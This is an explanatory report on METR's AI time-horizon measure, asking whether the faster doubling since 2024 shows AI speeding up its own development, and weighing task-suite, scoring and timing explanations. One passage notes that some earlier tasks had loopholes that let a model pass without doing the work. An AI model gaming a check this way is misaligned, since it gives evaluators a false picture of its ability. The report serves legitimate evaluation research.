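# Faster doubling of AI time horizons as evidence of a feedback loop in AI development

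## What is an AI time horizon, and what does its doubling time measure?

An AI time horizon measures how long a task an AI system can complete, where a task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates what AI systems can do, introduced the measure in March 2025. Each time horizon is defined for a particular success rate, which is 50% unless stated otherwise. METR expects a model with a one-hour time horizon to succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

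The time horizon became a well-known measure because it grew so steadily. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps every four or five months since 2024. The doubling time is how long the horizon takes to double. When it shortens, the horizon grows faster than it would at a constant exponential rate.

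A shortening of the doubling time could be an early sign that AI has begun to speed up its own development. In the podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (AXRP, 2026), the METR researcher David Rein explains that companies improve their models by combining computing power, data and skilled labour. If AI could supply the labour, better AI would do more research, which would produce still better AI, creating a feedback loop. Rein adds that the loop might stall, because extra labour may help little without more computing power and data. Takeoff is the passage from AI that assists researchers to AI far beyond human ability, and its speed is how long this takes. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* refers to economic models in which automated AI research compresses many years of progress into months.

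### How METR builds a time horizon

METR needs tasks of very different lengths, so Kwa and colleagues assembled 170, nearly all from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They wrote 66 single-step questions that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. Another 97 tasks, mostly from a collection called HCAST, take from a minute to 30 hours, and seven machine-learning research problems from a benchmark called RE-Bench take eight hours each. One three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. One of the eight-hour tasks is to rewrite a tool for testing trading strategies so that it runs about 30 times faster.

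METR has since changed the original suite, TH1. In January 2026 it released TH1.1, an enlarged suite of about 230 tasks in some 80 families of similar tasks (METR, 2026). TH2 followed in November 2026, alongside *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). TH2 adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

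METR then times people on the tasks. For TH1, it collected more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, by professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. It sets each task's length to the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if one person needs one hour and another four, the task counts as two hours long (the square root of 1 × 4) rather than two and a half. Rein explains that some people take many times longer than others, and the slowest would dominate an ordinary average.

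He also explains why METR leaves out failed attempts. A person may fail because they have never used a particular tool or because they got bored, and METR learns little about the task from either kind of failure. A success is firmer evidence that someone can do the task in that time. For 21 of the HCAST tasks, METR had no human timings and relied on its researchers' estimates.

Then AI agents attempt the same tasks. An agent is a model plus a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and feeds the results of its actions back to it. Each agent tries each task about eight times, and METR counts every attempt as a pass or a fail. If a task has a graded score, an attempt passes when it reaches a level that represents human performance. METR gives less weight to each task in a large family, so that twenty variants of one puzzle do not dominate the results.

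Across the suite, the longer a task takes people, the less often models succeed at it. When Kwa and colleagues regressed the models' average success rate on the logarithm of human time, the fit explained about 80% of the variation. This relationship is what allows one number to summarise an agent. For each agent, they fit a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve that statisticians use for yes-or-no outcomes:

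p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. For each agent, the fit estimates h and the steepness β, which determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

With natural logarithms, the same formula reads p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), so for a given β, p depends only on the ratio of task length to horizon. An agent with a one-hour horizon and a β of 0.86 has a predicted 97% chance of success on a one-minute task, 80% on a 12-minute task, 50% on a one-hour task and 20% on a five-hour task.

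The 80% time horizon comes from the same curve, read at 80% success instead of 50%. For the agent above it is 12 minutes, a fifth of the 50% horizon. This ratio is typical, as Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The choice of success rate therefore greatly affects the horizon length that METR reports, but it has much less effect on the growth rate. If β stays roughly the same from one model to the next, the 80% horizon stays at roughly the same fraction of the 50% horizon, and the two double together. The measured doubling times were 204 and 207 days.

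### What the number does not mean

The hours in a two-hour horizon measure how difficult the task is, not how long the agent works. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which it updates with new results, that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write in one go what a person would write in stages.

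The 50% success rate that defines a time horizon partly reflects which tasks an agent can do at all, so an agent with a two-hour horizon won't necessarily succeed on half its attempts at each two-hour task. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, attempted the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on roughly a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

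METR measures a task's length by how long it takes skilled professionals who have the instructions and little other context, like a freelancer on the first day. Someone who already knows the project is much faster. When Kwa and colleagues gave real fixes from METR's own code to both groups, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A two-hour horizon therefore represents less than two hours of an experienced employee's work.

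It also gives little information about work outside software and research. METR (2026) reports that horizons differ between domains by orders of magnitude. Horizons for mathematics are fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had a horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. METR's tasks also have clear instructions and results that a program can check, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score.

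A task's length refers to a single connected piece of work. A thousand separate one-hour math problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. METR has in mind something more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

Time horizons measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, whereas examiners usually rank questions by how few people can answer them. Rein's reason for using time is that models already do well on questions that demand years of study, yet fail at chores that need many steps in a row. He wanted a measure that depends as little as possible on expertise and comes closer to the number of actions a task requires. He says that idea is hard to define, and human time is a proxy for it.

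### From time horizons to a doubling time

Suppose the best model's horizon is H1 at one date and H2 at a later date. The doubling time is

T = elapsed time / log2(H2/H1)

The number of doublings is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the later and earlier horizons. If the horizon rises from 1 hour to 8 hours in 12 months, it has doubled three times, so its doubling time is 4 months. The formula also works when the ratio is not a power of two. A rise from 1 hour to 5 hours in 12 months is 2.3 doublings, or one every 5.2 months. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows by a factor of about 3.3 each year, and one that doubles every four months grows by a factor of 8.

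METR does not rely on two models. It takes those that were the best available when they came out and plots each one's horizon against its release date. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, calls the resulting chart a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a large synthesis of research on AI's capabilities and risks. METR then fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon. If the horizon doubles every T months, then after t months it is H(t) = H(0) × 2^(t/T), and taking logarithms gives

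log2 H(t) = log2 H(0) + t/T

This is the equation of a straight line with slope 1/T, the number of doublings per month. Steady doubling therefore appears as a straight line on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step up multiplies the horizon by the same factor. A shorter doubling time gives a steeper line, so the line bends upward if the doubling time shortens. On an ordinary vertical axis, even steady doubling would look nearly flat for years and then rise steeply.

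The doubling time is easier to measure than the horizon of any one model. METR's error bars for a single model have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, but the errors tend to run the same way for every model, since a suite with unusually easy tasks raises all the measured horizons. If every horizon were really half its measured value, the rise from 1 hour to 8 would become a rise from half an hour to 4, which is still three doublings. An error cancels like this only if it is the same at every length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that it is not quite the same, since going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A doubling time counts doublings of human time, and some of these require more progress from AI developers than others.

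### One bend, or a line that keeps bending

The doubling time can shorten in two ways. It may drop once, say from seven months to four, and stay there, so that the line on the logarithmic chart is straight except for a single kink. Or it may keep falling, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before and the line curves upwards. Writers often call this second pattern superexponential growth.

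The early data can look almost the same in both cases. The table starts from a horizon of one hour and compares no change in doubling time, a single change, and a case in which the first doubling takes four months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The figures are illustrative calculations, not forecasts.

| Months later | Doubling stays at 7 months | One change, to 4 months | 4 months, then 10% less each time |
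|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.8 hours | 2.8 hours | 2.9 hours |
| 12 | 3.3 hours | 8 hours | 10.5 hours |
| 18 | 5.9 hours | 23 hours | 51 hours |
| 24 | 11 hours | 64 hours | 418 hours |

After a year, the single change and the continuing one differ by less than METR's usual error for one model, but after two years they are far apart. In the continuing case, the doublings take 4, 3.6, 3.24 months and so on. Infinitely many of them add up to only 40 months, so the formula reaches infinity at that point. No real quantity would follow it all the way, though Kwa and colleagues remark that an AI with fully general ability could technically have an infinite time horizon.

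Which pattern holds matters a lot for the idea of a feedback loop, because a one-off improvement in how companies train models could produce a single kink with no further acceleration. In September 2025, Rein guessed that the doubling time had shifted once, to four months, and that growth was still exponential. He had very low confidence in this guess and thought it "pretty sketchy" to fit lines with kinks in them to 10 or 15 data points.

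### Three proposed explanations

The explanation that has drawn the most attention is that AI tools already make AI developers more productive, so each generation of models arrives sooner or is better than it would otherwise have been. On this account, a feedback loop is shortening the doubling time.

Another explanation is a change in how companies train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a checker scores the result, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. Reasoning models have learned through this training to work through a problem at length before answering. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Rein, observed that models rose above METR's old trend line once reasoning models arrived. According to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report, reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the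 answer, but is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm. All of METR's original tasks had results that a computer could check.

The doubling time might also have shortened because of which tasks METR included at each length and how it timed them. Changing the task suite can shift the result considerably. METR's estimate of the doubling time for models from 2023 onwards was about 165 days with TH1 and about 131 days with TH1.1 (METR, 2026).

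A separate measure is useful because a quirk of METR's tasks may not show up in other tests. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from 41 benchmarks, by Epoch AI's count, into a single scale. Epoch AI uses a method from educational testing that can compare students who took different exams. It estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together from the scores, so a model earns a higher ECI by doing well on harder benchmarks. METR instead sets each task's difficulty in advance, based on how long the task takes humans.

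The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) isn't measured in hours and has no doubling time, so faster progress appears as more points per year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on the scale and GPT-5 at its medium setting scores 150. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, lists detecting sudden accelerations, such as those automated AI research might cause, as one of its uses. Its test looks for a single breakpoint at which progress speeds up. Epoch AI acknowledges that a real acceleration might be more continuous, and that detecting one would need a different method.

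## How much has the doubling time shortened since 2024?

METR estimates that the longest AI time horizon has doubled every six and a half to seven months since 2019. For models released from 2024 onward, its estimates of the doubling time range from just under three months to a little over three and a half, so growth has recently been about twice as fast as the long-run trend. Most of that shortening was visible by the end of 2025. METR's later figures don't clearly show a further fall in the doubling time, but they are too noisy to rule one out.

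### The estimates in order

The evidence that the doubling time had shortened was still weak in March 2025. Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of seven months from 13 leading models released between 2019 and early 2025. The last was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of about 50 minutes. They suggested that growth had been faster from 2024 onward, but they based this on only about six models, and one of their checks did not support it. When they left out the single-step questions, horizons grew between 2023 and 2025 at a rate within 11% of the rate for the whole period.

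OpenAI released the reasoning model o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5 in August. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 (AGI is artificial general intelligence). Progress in 2025 was therefore about 50% faster than the historical rate. He had thought a much larger jump was possible, to horizons of eight hours by August, but GPT-5 reached a little over two. He thought the data were also consistent with a one-time bump when o3 came out, followed by a return towards the older pace. He expected doublings of about 170 days over the next two years.

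The fullest set of estimates comes from METR's move to the TH1.1 task suite in January 2026. METR re-measured 14 of the 33 models that had TH1 horizons. None of the 14 was released before 2023, so METR kept the TH1 horizons of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 for the long-run trend. The long-run doubling time was 196 days on both suites. For models released since 2024, it was 109 days on TH1 and 89 days on TH1.1, a drop of about a fifth. The drop was also about a fifth for models released since 2023.

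Within weeks, the new suite, TH1.1, was nearly saturated. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, says the best models already succeed on most of its tasks, leaving too few hard ones to tell strong models apart. On 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It estimated that the model's time horizon was at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. That interval includes METR's 12-hour estimate for an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6.

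In METR's update of 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months across TH1.1 and the harder TH2. Public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on TH2's checkable tasks.

| Published | Suite | Models counted | Doubling time (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025, Kwa and colleagues | TH1 | 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months |
| August 2025, Redwood Research | TH1 | long run | 210 days (6.9 months) |
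| | TH1 | 2024 | 185 days (6.1 months) |
| | TH1 | 2025, to August | 135 days (4.4 months) |
| January 2026, METR | TH1 | since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) |
| | TH1 | since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) |
| | TH1.1 | since 2023 | 131 days (107–161) |
| | TH1 | since 2024 | 109 days (3.6 months) |
| | TH1.1 | since 2024 | 89 days (2.9 months) |
| November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues | TH1.1 and TH2 | public models to November 2026 | 3.6 months (110 days) |

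A horizon of one working month, which Kwa and colleagues count as 167 hours, is about 200 times Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50 minutes, or 7.6 doublings. Models would reach it in the second half of 2029 if the horizon doubles every seven months, and around the middle of 2027 if it doubles every 3.6 months.

### One step or a continuing fall?

METR's January estimates of the doubling time are shorter for later starting years: 196 days since 2019, 131 since 2023 and 89 since 2024, using TH1.1 where it is available. A doubling time that kept shrinking would produce this pattern, but so would a single drop. If the horizon doubled every seven months until the end of 2023 and every three months after that, the years 2023 to 2025 would contain about 1.7 slow doublings and 8 fast ones. The average doubling time over those years would be 3.7 months, even though the rate changed only once.

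Comparing estimates of the recent pace made at different dates is more informative. In early 2026 some analysts put recent growth at about tenfold a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months, the same as METR's November figure. METR's January estimates for models since 2024 were 3.6 months on TH1 and 2.9 months on TH1.1. So the estimated doubling time stayed the same or rose slightly between January and November 2026, which fits a single drop followed by a steady pace better than a continuing fall.

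The estimates are too uncertain to establish how much the doubling time has shortened. The TH1.1 interval for models since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, so a real fall from, say, 150 days to 115 could easily go undetected. METR gave no interval for its estimates since 2024, which use fewer models. METR computes its intervals by repeatedly resampling the tasks and attempts while keeping the list of models fixed, so they indicate how much the doubling time might change with different tasks or attempts, but not how much it depends on which models happened to come out.

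The same intervals give only moderate support to the original shortening. On TH1, the interval since 2023 (129 to 211 days) overlaps heavily with the interval since 2019 (162 to 223 days). On TH1.1, the recent interval ends at 161 days, just below the start of the long-run one. But the long-run estimate also covers the fast years, so it understates how slow the early years were.

The idea from Redwood Research's Greenblatt of a bump at o3 can be checked against horizons from a single task suite, TH1.1. On that suite, o3 had a horizon of 121 minutes, GPT-5 had 214 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in late November 2025, had 320. From o3 to Opus 4.5 is 1.4 doublings in a little over seven months, or about 158 days each. Greenblatt had predicted 170 days, so his reading looked good at the end of 2025. In February 2026, Opus 4.6 came out with a horizon of about 12 hours, which shortened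 the doubling time since o3 to about 115 days, or 3.8 months. That makes the faster pace he had considered unlikely look more plausible. He had given a 25% chance that models would do month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028, and calculated that this would take doublings of 96 days on average.

METR also compared an exponential, which has a constant doubling time, with a hyperbola, whose doubling time keeps shrinking until the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. The exponential fitted much better, but the comparison covers only models released up to March 2025, so it misses most of the fast period.

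Evidence from outside METR's tasks is also mixed. Epoch AI found acceleration on three metrics, concentrated in programming and mathematics. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) looks at the AECI, the version of Epoch AI's index that METR used to track Anthropic's models. He grants that, from public models alone, one could argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos with the pace otherwise unchanged, but he argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. METR's estimates from public models cannot be used to test this claim.

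### How far one model can move the estimate

Opus 4.6 changed the apparent doubling time so much because an estimate based on two neighbouring models is extremely sensitive to error. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 about two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR estimated time horizons of about 5 hours for Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6. That is 1.26 doublings (log₂(12/5)) in 2.5 months, or a doubling time of about 2 months, which is shorter than any of the fitted estimates.

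The interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The next table keeps Opus 4.5 at 5 hours and varies only the later model's value.

| Horizon of Opus 4.6 | Origin of the figure | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | low end of the interval | 30 months |
| 7.2 hours | private tasks only | 4.8 months |
| 9 hours | all tasks, ignoring failures on short ones | 2.9 months |
| 12 hours | METR's main estimate | 2.0 months |
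| 66 hours | high end of the interval | 0.7 months |

The low end of the range implies almost no growth, and none at all if Opus 4.5's time horizon is the 320 minutes that METR published in January instead of a round 5 hours.

The middle rows show that a few tasks can change the main estimate substantially. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, so a developer could in principle train on them. When METR left these out, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, while those of other models generally changed by 5 to 10%. The drop came almost entirely from a few machine-learning research problems in RE-Bench, on which Opus 4.6 scored far higher than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR judged the scores legitimate because the model does especially well on optimisation problems. Its strong results on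 these few tasks were enough to shorten the implied doubling time from 4.8 months to 2.

The nine-hour figure comes from a property of the logistic curve. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, a strictly better result than its real one, the estimated horizon went down. The curve assigns a capable model a near-certain chance of passing trivial tasks, so even occasional failures on them make the fitted curve shallower, and it crosses 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures makes the curve steeper and shortens the estimated horizon.

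The interval for Opus 4.5 on TH1.1 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, so its upper end is above METR's main estimate for Opus 4.6. But both models attempted the same tasks, so their errors partly cancel, and the ratio between their horizons is less uncertain than the two intervals suggest.

Any single error also matters less over a longer window. If METR overestimates the latest model's horizon by a factor of two, it counts one doubling too many. Correcting this would remove most of the 1.26 doublings measured between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Over two years at 3.6 months per doubling, it would remove one of 6.7 doublings and lengthen the doubling time to 4.2 months. METR's one known modelling mistake had a smaller effect. Until 3 March 2026, its fitting method penalised steep curves, and removing the penalty lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. That is about a third of a doubling, which would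 add only a few days to the 89-day estimate from January.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, reached a similar result. It carried the uncertainty in human completion times through to the final results, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. Individual horizons were much less stable. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people moved them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the doubling time itself could change, but testing this would take data that METR has not published.

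### Ajeya Cotra's forecast for 2026

Uncertainty about the recent pace made it harder for Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, to predict on 14 January 2026 what the longest AI time horizon would be at the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. She raised her median to 24 hours because the recent pace might be faster, and put her 20th and 80th percentiles at about 15 and 40 hours.

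Starting from Opus 4.5's 5 hours in late November 2025, these figures correspond to doubling times of about 8.3 months for 15 hours, 5.8 months for 24 hours and 4.4 months for 40 hours. Even on TH1, METR had measured a faster pace for models since 2024 than her 80th percentile. In effect, she gave most weight to the long-run trend.

By 5 March she considered the forecast much too conservative, because Opus 4.6 was already halfway to her median with ten months left. She did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, but she noted that of the suite's 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. She now guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it. Reaching 100 hours by then would take about 4.3 doublings from Opus 4.5, or one every three months.

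In November, the longest horizon METR reported for a public model was 27 hours. That is close to the January forecast's original median and far below 100 hours, so the forecast looks better than it did in March. Growth from 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February to 27 hours in November is only 1.2 doublings in nine months, which would mean a doubling time of nearly eight months. Using the 7.2 hours Opus 4.6 scored on private tasks as the starting point gives 4.7 months.

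Neither calculation is a sound estimate, because the 12 hours comes from TH1.1 and the 27 hours from TH2. Changing the test suite can shift a model's horizon substantially, as when GPT-5's rose by 55% between TH1 and TH1.1. Still, the comparison is a reason for caution about the 3.6-month doubling time. At that pace, public models' horizons should have grown from Opus 4.5's 5 hours to about 50 hours by November 2026. Either TH2 gives lower horizons than TH1.1 to equally capable models, or TH1.1 overstated the horizons of the strongest models, or public models' horizons took longer than 3.6 months to double during 2026.

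Cotra also doubts that a horizon of several weeks would mean much. A team can usefully divide a month-long software project, but not an hour of debugging. If agents could reliably finish 80-hour pieces, and other agents could divide up the work and keep records, they might make steady progress on projects of any size. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly might take two months. Redwood Research's Greenblatt similarly expects horizons to lose their clear meaning once models can do month-long tasks with 80% reliability. If either of them is right, measured horizons could rise very quickly, and the doubling time become much shorter, even if developers kept improving their models at the same rate.

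## Could the tasks or the scoring have produced the shortening?

METR's tasks and scoring have probably made the shortening look larger than it was, but no measured fault is big enough to account for all of it. Overstating every horizon by the same factor does not change the doubling time, so a fault matters only if it affects later models differently from earlier ones. The long tasks are the weakest part of METR's suites, and their faults affect later models differently because only recent models have horizons long enough to depend on those tasks.

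### Measuring the same models twice

The move from TH1 to TH1.1 was a natural experiment because METR measured many of the same models with both suites. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which took the total from 170 to 228. All the new tasks came from HCAST. Most of the tasks it removed or revised had confusing instructions, scoring errors, or loopholes that let a model pass without doing the work. The number of tasks that take humans eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

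The older models' horizons went down and the newer ones' went up:

| Model | Release | TH1 horizon | TH1.1 horizon | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4, November version | November 2023 | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
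| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

In the two years from the November 2023 GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, the time horizon doubled 5.1 times on the old suite, TH1, and 6.5 times on the new one, TH1.1. That is one doubling every 4.8 months on TH1 and every 3.8 months on TH1.1. Nearly nine tenths of the difference comes from GPT-4's lower horizon on TH1.1, and the rest from Opus 4.5's higher one.

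METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them. Since neither suite is the correct one, the gap of about a fifth between their doubling times gives a rough idea of how much a reasonable choice of tasks can change the result. Both suites show much faster growth since 2024 than the long-run trend. But 155 of the original tasks remain in TH1.1, some in revised form, so a flaw they share would affect both results.

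METR also replaced the software that runs the agents. To isolate its effect, METR ran five models on the original tasks with both the old and new versions. With the new software, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 to 6 minutes and o3's from 94 to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Only the drops in GPT-4o's and o3's scores were statistically significant. Measured from GPT-4o to Opus 4.5, the doubling time would be 3.7 months with the old software and about 3.4 with the new, so changing the software alone can shift it by about a tenth.

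TH2 departs further from the original test. According to Newsroom America, METR's researchers score the results of at least one of its open-ended tasks. The 3.6-month doubling time from Kinniment and colleagues uses results from both TH1.1 and TH2, so an upward shift between the two suites as large as GPT-5's 55% would look like more than two months of progress.

### Running out of hard tasks

By early 2026, the best models had nearly saturated TH1.1. METR estimates a model's horizon by finding the task length at which it starts to fail, which requires many tasks both shorter and longer than that length. TH1.1 has no task longer than 30 hours, so it has few tasks longer than the horizon of a model that reaches 12 hours.

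If a suite contains 20 tasks close to a model's 50% horizon and the model passes half of them, the measured success rate has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20), or about 11 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which imply a success curve with a steepness β of roughly 0.6. Near the 50% mark, its chance of success drops by only about 15 points each time tasks become 2.7 times longer. An 11-point error in the success rate therefore changes the estimated horizon by about a factor of two, and an error twice as large changes it by more than a factor of four.

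Repeating each task eight times does little to narrow the error bars, and only adding more long tasks would. Fithian and his co-author Drew Nguyen found that a model's attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the attempts were independent. Eight attempts at one task therefore provide little more information than one attempt.

Long tasks are expensive to make. Timing fifty 32-hour tasks twice each would take 3,200 hours of specialist work. According to *Against the METR graph*, by the critic Nathan Witkin, METR paid its testers 50 to 100 dollars an hour plus bonuses. At those rates, the timings alone would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. METR had measured human times for only 5 of TH1.1's 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the other 26.

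In a March 2026 research note for METR, Alexander Barry examined how errors in task lengths affect the results. He found that about 80% of estimates fell within a factor of four of the true length, and that 80% of single timings fell within a factor of three. The tasks listed as longest are more likely to be overestimated, because a task that takes 8 hours but is estimated at 20 counts among them, while a 20-hour task estimated at 8 does not. This inflates the horizons of the strongest models.

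To estimate how much errors in the task lengths had inflated the horizons, Barry added more random errors, measured how much the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to a task suite with no errors. This put Opus 4.6's horizon at 7 hours 38 minutes, 36% below the published figure. He considers the estimate very uncertain and could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. The correction made little difference for models before Opus 4.5.

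The shape of the fitted curve also affects the horizon estimates. When Barry gave all models' curves the same steepness, the fit predicted held-out results better than any of his alternatives and put Opus 4.6's horizon at a little over 8 hours. Most of the reasonable changes he tried lowered the horizons of recent models. Saturation therefore adds noise and probably also exaggerates the latest part of the trend.

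Thomas Kwa, one of the original paper's main authors, concedes in a January 2026 note for METR that a systematic error in the lengths of the longer tasks could lead METR to misjudge how much growth sped up in 2025. His colleague Tom Cunningham had pointed out to him that such an error was possible because most of those tasks have no human timings.

Such an error would need to be very large to produce the whole shortening. The next table shows the trend over the 27 months from the November 2023 GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 and adds one correction at a time, each of which lengthens the doubling time.

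| Horizons used | GPT-4, November 2023 | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's main estimates | 3.6 minutes | 12 hours | 3.5 months |
| Corrected for errors in task length | 3.6 minutes | 7.6 hours | 3.9 months |
| The same, on private tasks only | 3.6 minutes | 5.3 hours | 4.2 months |
| The same, with GPT-4's horizon from TH1 | 8.5 minutes | 5.3 hours | 5.2 months |

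With all three corrections, the horizon still doubles faster than every seven months. At the seven-month pace, Opus 4.6 would have had a horizon of about 52 minutes, or two hours from the higher starting point. But it solved most of the suite's longest tasks at least some of the time, which is hard to reconcile with either horizon unless those tasks are much shorter than METR thinks.

### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

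METR's formula assumes that every doubling of a task's human time makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, tested this in October 2026 on TH1.1's 228 tasks and the results of 26 AI systems. They used item-response theory, the approach from educational testing behind Epoch AI's index. In simplified form, their fuller model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · θ, where θ = f(log₂ t) + a deviation for the task and its family

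Here p is the chance of success, α is the AI's ability, θ is the task's difficulty, t is the task's human time, and f converts human time into difficulty. METR's method in effect makes f a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian instead used a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, and required only that it never decrease.

The fitted curve is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes people 20 minutes is hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes them 4. To check that the bend was real, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly hid a fifth of the task families, fitted the models to the rest and predicted the hidden results. Their models did better than the straight line on all 12 accuracy measures. Much of the improvement came from six AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for the strongest AIs the methods gave nearly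 the same answer.

A horizon is easier to double where f is flat. If f barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, a small gain in ability moves the task length at which a model succeeds half the time from a few minutes to half an hour. An acceleration might appear on the chart just because the leading models had reached this stretch of f.

The dates fit this suspicion well. The models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes were released between March 2023, when the first GPT-4 came out, and June 2024, when the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. The longest horizon was still about 4 minutes when Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached an hour by February 2025. The leading models therefore crossed most of the flat stretch within a year, during the period when the doubling time seems to have shortened. The horizon doubled about four times between the November 2023 GPT-4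 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and three of those doublings were between 3.6 and 30 minutes.

Later growth counts against this explanation. If the flat stretch had caused the fast growth, growth should have slowed once the leading models were past it. But the horizon doubled every 3.8 months from the November 2023 GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and every 3.7 months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, when all the leading models' horizons were above 30 minutes.

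Nguyen and Fithian's paper gives another reason to doubt this explanation. Their estimates of ability, α, put on the same scale as METR's chart, matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and better than their own corrected horizons did. METR estimates each model's horizon from its results on every task, so a flat stretch in one part of the range barely changes the estimate. METR's chart in effect plots ability, labelled in minutes, so the bend in its line is also a bend in ability, at least as item-response theory measures it. The corrected horizons do reflect the flat stretch, so they would jump more abruptly as models crossed it.

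The same problem could recur with longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising in a straight line beyond the present range of task lengths, and they warn that checks based on METR's straight-line formula would not detect a change. If difficulty levelled off again among TH2's longest tasks, growth would look faster than it is, while a steep rise in difficulty there would hide a real acceleration.

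### Who METR timed

Human times could also be wrong because of the people METR chose. METR's original calculation treats each task's human time as exact, even when it comes from one or two people or from a guess. When ErnestScribbler allowed for this uncertainty in the reanalysis of 29 November 2026, the horizons' confidence intervals widened by 14%, but the doubling time barely changed.

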